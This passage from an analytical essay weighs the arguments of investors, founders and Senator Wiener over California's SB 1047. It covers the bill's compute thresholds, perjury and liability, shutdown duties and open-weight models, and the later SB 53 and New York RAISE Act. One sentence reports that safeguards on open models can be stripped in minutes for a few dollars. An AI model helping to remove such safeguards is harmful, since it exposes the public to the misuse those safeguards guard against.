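The June interview contained worse errors. a16z's interviewer gave the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". Midha's answer correctly described a total, but the interviewer went on to claim that the bill's parameters would have made a 1990s Macintosh G4 a national security threat. Midha called this "a great historical example". A G4 performed roughly a billion operations per second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach 10^26. The history does support the narrower point that lawmakers who write a technical figure into law should plan to revise it.

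The firm also told Wiener that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, up from zero 16 months earlier, and that the number of covered models would probably at least triple within a year. But 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three models were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. Their developers had trained them from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26. No public model had reached it, and no models were covered.

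The firm's third piece of evidence was that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. It supported this by saying that many had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But the money a startup raises can cover several models and other expenses. Suppose a startup raises $150 million, spends $100 million of it on compute, and trains four equally large models. Each model costs $25 million, a quarter of the bill's cost condition. At $3 an hour, that buys about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or about an eighth of the compute threshold.

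At least one young company did exceed the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that the first model in its data above 10^26 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. xAI was less than two years old, and a16z was one of its investors. But it had raised $6 billion in a single round in May 2024, so it could afford legal help.

### How many models would cross

The firm's prediction that the number of covered models would grow quickly was better supported. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528. The growth from 10 to 30 matches a16z's guess of a tripling, though a year or so later and for a different threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's lower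 threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

These figures count models, and one large laboratory can train several. Epoch AI also didn't apply SB 1047's cost condition, which would exclude more models as computing got cheaper. So 200 models above 10^26 would not mean 200 regulated startups. But with that many models above it, 10^26 would no longer describe the frontier well, and Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover only 11 notable models in 2030, in the median projection.

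It has become harder to track how much compute the largest training runs use. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. In the same summary, it estimated that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Either growth has slowed or the largest recent runs aren't public, and outsiders can't easily tell which. A compute threshold that developers report against would help answer that question.

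Models trained with less compute may matter more. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. If the open-weight models reach similar capabilities with less compute, a rule based on 10^26 could cover the best closed model but miss a nearly equal one that anyone can download a few months later.

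### Who could move the line

Ramaswamy claimed in the letter that the bill imposed "no requirements or guardrails" on the Frontier Model Division's power to change the compute figures. But the bill required the division to cover the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. The division had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous, look at similar federal thresholds, and take input from academics, industry and the open-source community.

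These criteria are loose, but for models trained from scratch, the $100 million condition was a hard limit that only new legislation could change. a16z correctly pointed out that fine-tuning had no such limit. At $3 an hour, the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $62 million to reach, so few startups would have reached it in 2024. But from 2027 the office could have lowered the threshold, and only the general criteria would have stopped it from covering a company that spent $1 million. The firm was therefore right to correct Wiener's claim that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, although he mentioned large-scale fine-tuning elsewhere in the same letter.

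It correctly observed that the bill set no minimum compute or cost for "covered model derivatives", but wrongly concluded that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The bill placed its safety duties on "developers", and a startup that fine-tuned a covered model with less compute than the threshold did not count as one. The missing minimum mattered to the original developer, who remained responsible for derivatives. It could therefore have discouraged companies from releasing weights that startups wanted to use.

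Wiener closed most of the fine-tuning gap with amendments in August. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model would not be a developer and would have no obligations. Calvin was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, but the final text matches his account. No agency could change the $10 million figure. Only a company's own fine-tuning counted toward it, so a company couldn't inherit obligations from someone else's earlier fine-tuning. The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its power over the compute figures to an existing agency.

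The final text that the California Legislature passed still counted unmodified copies as derivatives, with no minimum. It also added the $10 million minimum to the definition of fine-tuned derivatives. Read literally, the new definition excluded a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars, although cheap fine-tuning is a common way to strip a model's safeguards. The developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications, but this exclusion went further than startups needed.

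### Misuse instead of models

Midha instead proposed "zero liability at the model layer", with rules for high-risk applications and malicious users. The August letter added that federal law already criminalizes biological weapons, weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks, so the bill would bring little extra benefit.

Those laws punish the attacker, but they don't give a developer much reason to find out whether its model would help one. Governments often punish misuse and regulate the supplier as well. Manufacturers of explosives need a license, for example, even though murder is already a crime. Midha's examples of misuse, which were targeted phishing, deepfakes and misinformation, were also much milder than the bill's critical harms. He conceded that models may let bad actors attack faster and at larger scale, but said the methods were the same as before. He dismissed the danger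 of models that "autonomously go rogue" as highly unlikely, but a model doesn't have to go rogue for someone to use it to make a weapon.

### Newsom's veto

When Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, he seemed to accept a16z's first objection. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions whenever a large model performed them.

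a16z mainly feared that the threshold would cover too many companies, while Newsom mainly worried that it would miss dangerous models. A law that followed his reasoning could cover small developers that SB 1047 did not. Biden's order had partly addressed his concern with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data, but SB 1047 had no similar provision.

Newsom vetoed the bill, as the investors wanted, but he supported regulating the models and also rejected much of Andreessen Horowitz's broader case. The firm had told Wiener that the bill was unconstitutional and unnecessary. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it rested on evidence.

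### The threshold after SB 1047

In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and focused on transparency. The drafting had moved toward the critics by July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding a $100 million revenue test to spare smaller startups. The attorney general could update the definition of a "large developer", but could not extend it to poorly funded developers, or to those far behind the frontier, without new legislation. a16z had criticized SB 1047 for lacking this kind of limit.

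Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The final law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom had criticized compute thresholds, but he accepted the same number once it triggered mostly disclosure. The revenue test protects small companies more directly than a compute threshold does, though it also exempts laboratories with billions in funding but no revenue from the heaviest duties.

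New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models distilled from a covered model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Distillation can give a cheaper model the abilities of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

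The same month, a16z published proposals for a federal law, based on the principle that government should regulate the use of AI and not its development. It wanted Congress to punish harmful uses and leave states little power over how companies build models. This approach would need no compute threshold for safety testing because it would not require testing. But the firm also proposed a national transparency standard for models. To exempt small developers from that standard, lawmakers would still have to measure something about them, such as revenue or compute.

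## The Y Combinator founders' letter and the claim that SB 1047 would end open release

On June 21, 2024, two days after a16z published Midha's interview, Y Combinator released a letter against SB 1047 signed by more than 140 AI founders. It was addressed to Wiener and to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, told Politico's California Playbook that the letter "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours". The speed suggests that founders were worried, but the bill had undergone a major rewrite on June 20, and few signatories can have had time to study the new text.

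Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) and ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* quote the letter's main complaints. The founders argued that responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". They called the compute threshold arbitrary and said the definitions were so vague that they would be "fodder for judges". They thought the shutdown duty, or "kill switch", could amount to a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", and they expected AI companies to leave California. Within days, a16z issued an open letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

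The complaint about vagueness included the claim that the bill might cover Google's search algorithm. That was far-fetched, since the algorithm would have to be an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The prediction that companies would leave is harder to judge. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving to Texas. But Andreessen Horowitz pointed out in August that the bill contained no such wording, and that courts normally presume a state's law applies only within the state. The firm concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving. It also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, but that is harder to argue if the bill applied only within California.

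The firm cited tech job losses in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023 as evidence of California's decline. Yet the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade group, reported that more than 850 California AI startups had raised $31 billion in 2024. The association gave this figure in an August 6 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee opposing the bill (NVCA, 2024).

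That letter shows that opposition among investors went well beyond two firms, but it is not a reliable account of the bill. NVCA objected that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The phrase comes from an April version of the bill, reproduced in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A marked-up draft on LegiPlex had since replaced it with "provide reasonable assurance", and the June rewrite removed the whole exemption that contained it. Several of the association's sentences are also almost identical to sentences in the R Street Institute's coalition letter, which was already circulating in June, so the number of letters overstates how many organizations had analyzed the current text. The association also cited Biden's executive order, which a16z had fought, as a national standard that California should not diverge from.

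### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator's most alarming claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", had some basis in the bill's text. The June version, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), required the officer who signed the yearly certification to describe, under penalty of perjury, the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, and to assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. Perjury in California carries a sentence of up to four years.

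But according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), perjury requires willfully stating that something is true while knowing it is false. Suppose a chief technology officer certifies that her company's tests found that its model gave no real help with biological weapons, and a year later someone uses the model to make one. If she believed what she signed, she didn't commit perjury, however poor the tests were. She would have committed perjury when she signed if she had hidden test results showing such help, even if nobody ever misused the model. Wiener was therefore right to call Y Combinator's claim false.

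a16z had been more careful in June, when it wrote that "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities could land a developer in jail. In its August letter it accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury and made a narrower argument. An officer would have to swear to forecasts about events with no track record, and would worry about leaving something out. Lawyers would then advise startups to list every conceivable risk, and the state would learn less from the long list than from a short, candid one. The firm cited research on financial disclosure, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure went along with worse decisions by analysts.

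This argument is good even if nobody goes to prison, because a small chance of prosecution can make a lawyer cautious. But the firm overstated it by suggesting that an officer might face charges for omitting a dire consequence "regardless of likelihood". Omitting a risk that the officer honestly thought negligible is not a knowing lie. The firm also complained that developers would have to swear to the risks of their products before releasing them, but the bill's first certification was due within 30 days after release.

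Wiener removed the perjury clause in August. Calvin explains that developers would instead send the attorney general a "statement of compliance", which existing law on false documents would cover. Brookings thought this might make little difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often.

The founders also objected to civil liability. Wiener answered that injured people could already sue AI developers. Under his bill, he said, only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. His first point was right. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a state law that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims, but the rule it quoted concerns purely economic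 losses. Someone injured by a weapon has suffered more than an economic loss, and usually has no contract with the developer.

Wiener's second point was wrong when he made it. The July text allowed penalties for violations that harmed nobody, up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. His description became roughly accurate in August, when he limited most penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Brookings called this the most significant amendment and said it greatly reduced the bill's protective power.

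### Whether the shutdown duty reached released weights

The June text defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so Wiener read the definition as exempting downloaded copies because they were outside the developer's control. He told the investors that the latest amendment had made this "crystal clear".

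Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the word "controlled" appears only in the third item. A model remains a covered model after its developer publishes the weights, so the second item, read literally, covered it wherever it ran. No developer could meet that duty after an open release, so this reading would have supported Y Combinator's claim of a de facto ban.

Wiener still had the better interpretation. If the second item covered every copy on every computer, there would be little point in limiting the third to copies under the developer's control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also explained that its amendments were meant to exclude derivatives outside that control. Courts can consult such explanations when a text is ambiguous, as a16z noted in its letter. But a company about to spend $200 million on an open model might not want to rely on a court's reading. Brookings,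 which rejected the jail claim outright, called this dispute "more ambiguous".

It was also the second attempt to fix the problem. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes an earlier amendment that exempted models under certain licenses, in language that the California Chamber of Commerce found needlessly hard to interpret. The investors had found a real drafting flaw, but the third attempt fixed it with a few extra words. The final amendments limited the duty to covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled, and *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that it did not extend to released weights on other people's machines.

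Andreessen Horowitz also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, as they could a backdoor in encryption. That would be a serious risk if developers had to build the switch into the model. But the committee had changed the definition so that developers could build it into the hardware instead, and a company can stop a model on its own servers by turning them off.

The firm also worried, more realistically, that startups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if a court ordered its developer to shut it down. This would mainly have hurt startups that rented access to a closed model, since those with downloaded weights could have kept running them. In August Wiener removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as remedies, though courts could still order a developer to change or stop what it was doing.

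### Answering for other people's modifications

Suppose a large laboratory trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost well above $100 million, and publishes the weights. A startup downloads the model and fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations to help engineers find faults in computer networks. One of the startup's customers then uses the product to plan a cyberattack on a power grid, and the attack does $600 million of damage.

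The customer has committed a crime. The startup used one three-thousandth of the compute that would have made it a "developer" under the July text, so SB 1047 gave it no safety duties, though it still owed the public ordinary care. Before training, the laboratory had to identify tests that could give reasonable assurance about derivatives like the startup's. Before release, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable.

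The attack alone wouldn't have put the laboratory in breach of the bill. The attorney general would have had to show that the laboratory had failed in one of its duties, for example by never testing how the model behaved after fine-tuning. So the founders were wrong to suggest that developers would be liable for any misuse they hadn't predicted. But the bill would still have required the laboratory to give assurances about changes made by people it had no connection with.

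The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", but doubted that developers could answer for fine-tuned versions of their models. Responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned a model only if they used nearly a third of the original training compute. The committee observed that much less fine-tuning could matter. OpenAI's guidance indicated that roughly 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behavior, one 65-millionth of the about 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, according to leaked specifications. The original developer would have had to answer for any fine-tuning below the threshold, and the committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". Its remedy was to let the state adjust the threshold from 2027.

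The duty would have been easier to meet for a closed model. If the laboratory had kept the model on its own servers, customers could have fine-tuned it only through the laboratory's service. The laboratory could have screened their training data, watched for suspicious requests, closed accounts and quickly repaired weak safeguards. Its "reasonable assurance" could have rested partly on what it would do after release, whereas a developer releasing open weights would have had to get every safeguard right beforehand.

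Training an open model to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't have helped its developer comply much either. Brookings notes that a determined person can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and the bill expressly counted removing safeguards as a modification. The developer would probably have had to show that the model lacked dangerous abilities, whereas the developer of a closed model could have released one that had them if its safeguards were good enough.

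This is the best argument that SB 1047 disadvantaged open models, but Andreessen Horowitz barely made it. The open source section of its letter deals mostly with a proposed advisory committee. The firm feared courts would treat the committee's guidelines as standards, but the committee's evaluation guidelines were for open models that could not cause critical harm. The firm was right that the bill gave open developers no specific protection. The tax credits mentioned in the bill needed separate legislation and were for models the bill didn't cover.

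Whether the heavier burden was unfair depends on the model. If a model can seriously help someone attack a power grid, and anyone can remove its refusals for a few dollars, the bill was meant to make its open release harder. The burden is harder to justify when tests are inconclusive, because the same uncertainty could stop an open release but allow a closed one.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which had no venture funds to protect, shared this concern in a letter to Wiener on August 8. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group. Hugging Face had a commercial interest of its own because it runs a website where developers share open models. The three organizations called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster. But they said developers would have to certify outcomes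 that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify", especially for derivatives. They asked Wiener to define "reasonable assurance" more fully, since the bill said only that the term did not mean full or practical certainty.

Their analogy was weaker. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will type a ransom note on it. But a kidnapper can write the note by hand, and the bill was aimed at models that give criminals help they couldn't easily get elsewhere. It excluded harms from publicly accessible information.

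Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face also wanted the law to divide responsibility according to each party's ability to cause or prevent harm. In the power grid example, the startup would probably have more duties, because it chose the product's purpose and knew its customers. Y Combinator probably would not have welcomed this, since SB 1047 put the burden on the laboratory instead.

### What the August amendments changed

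Wiener's August 15 amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Brookings expected the new standard to be somewhat less demanding but more predictable, because courts have applied it for centuries. Developers also no longer had to specify their tests before training and could instead do so before release, once they had a model to examine.

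Another amendment limited the bill to harms that the developer had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin explains that a developer would not be responsible if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model without the developer's help. In the power grid example, the laboratory could argue that the customer would have managed the same attack with another model. This limit is close to NTIA's idea of marginal risk, and it helped open developers more than a promise to consult them would have. But Wiener had only eased the third complaint, because the laboratory still had to test for dangerous modifications and take reasonable care to prevent harm from derivatives.

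Wiener also met a16z's complaint about the Frontier Model Division by abolishing it, though its supervisory board remained and grew from five members to nine. Less than two weeks after the firm's letter, he had dealt with several of its main objections. The firm wasn't solely responsible for the changes, because many others had made the same points, and Anthropic had asked for the limit on penalties. Brookings thought that false claims that developers would have to "prove" their models safe had probably also helped to remove "reasonable assurance" from the bill.

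The amendments did not win the investors over. Casado was still a leading opponent when the Assembly passed the amended bill in late August (Sriram, *SB 1047 passes the CA house*). The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, also said its concerns from May remained. In December, after the veto, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) described him as a particularly forceful voice among the many venture capitalists who had opposed the bill. By then Casado said he was tired of investors leading the debate on regulation.

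Better drafting was never likely to change their minds. Midha had opposed any liability at the model level, and the founders' letter placed responsibility for misuse on people who abuse the technology. Wiener could change what developers had to swear to, who would enforce the rules and how much care the bill required. But he could not accept the investors' central demand without giving up the bill, because its purpose was to make developers of the largest models take precautions before anyone misused them.
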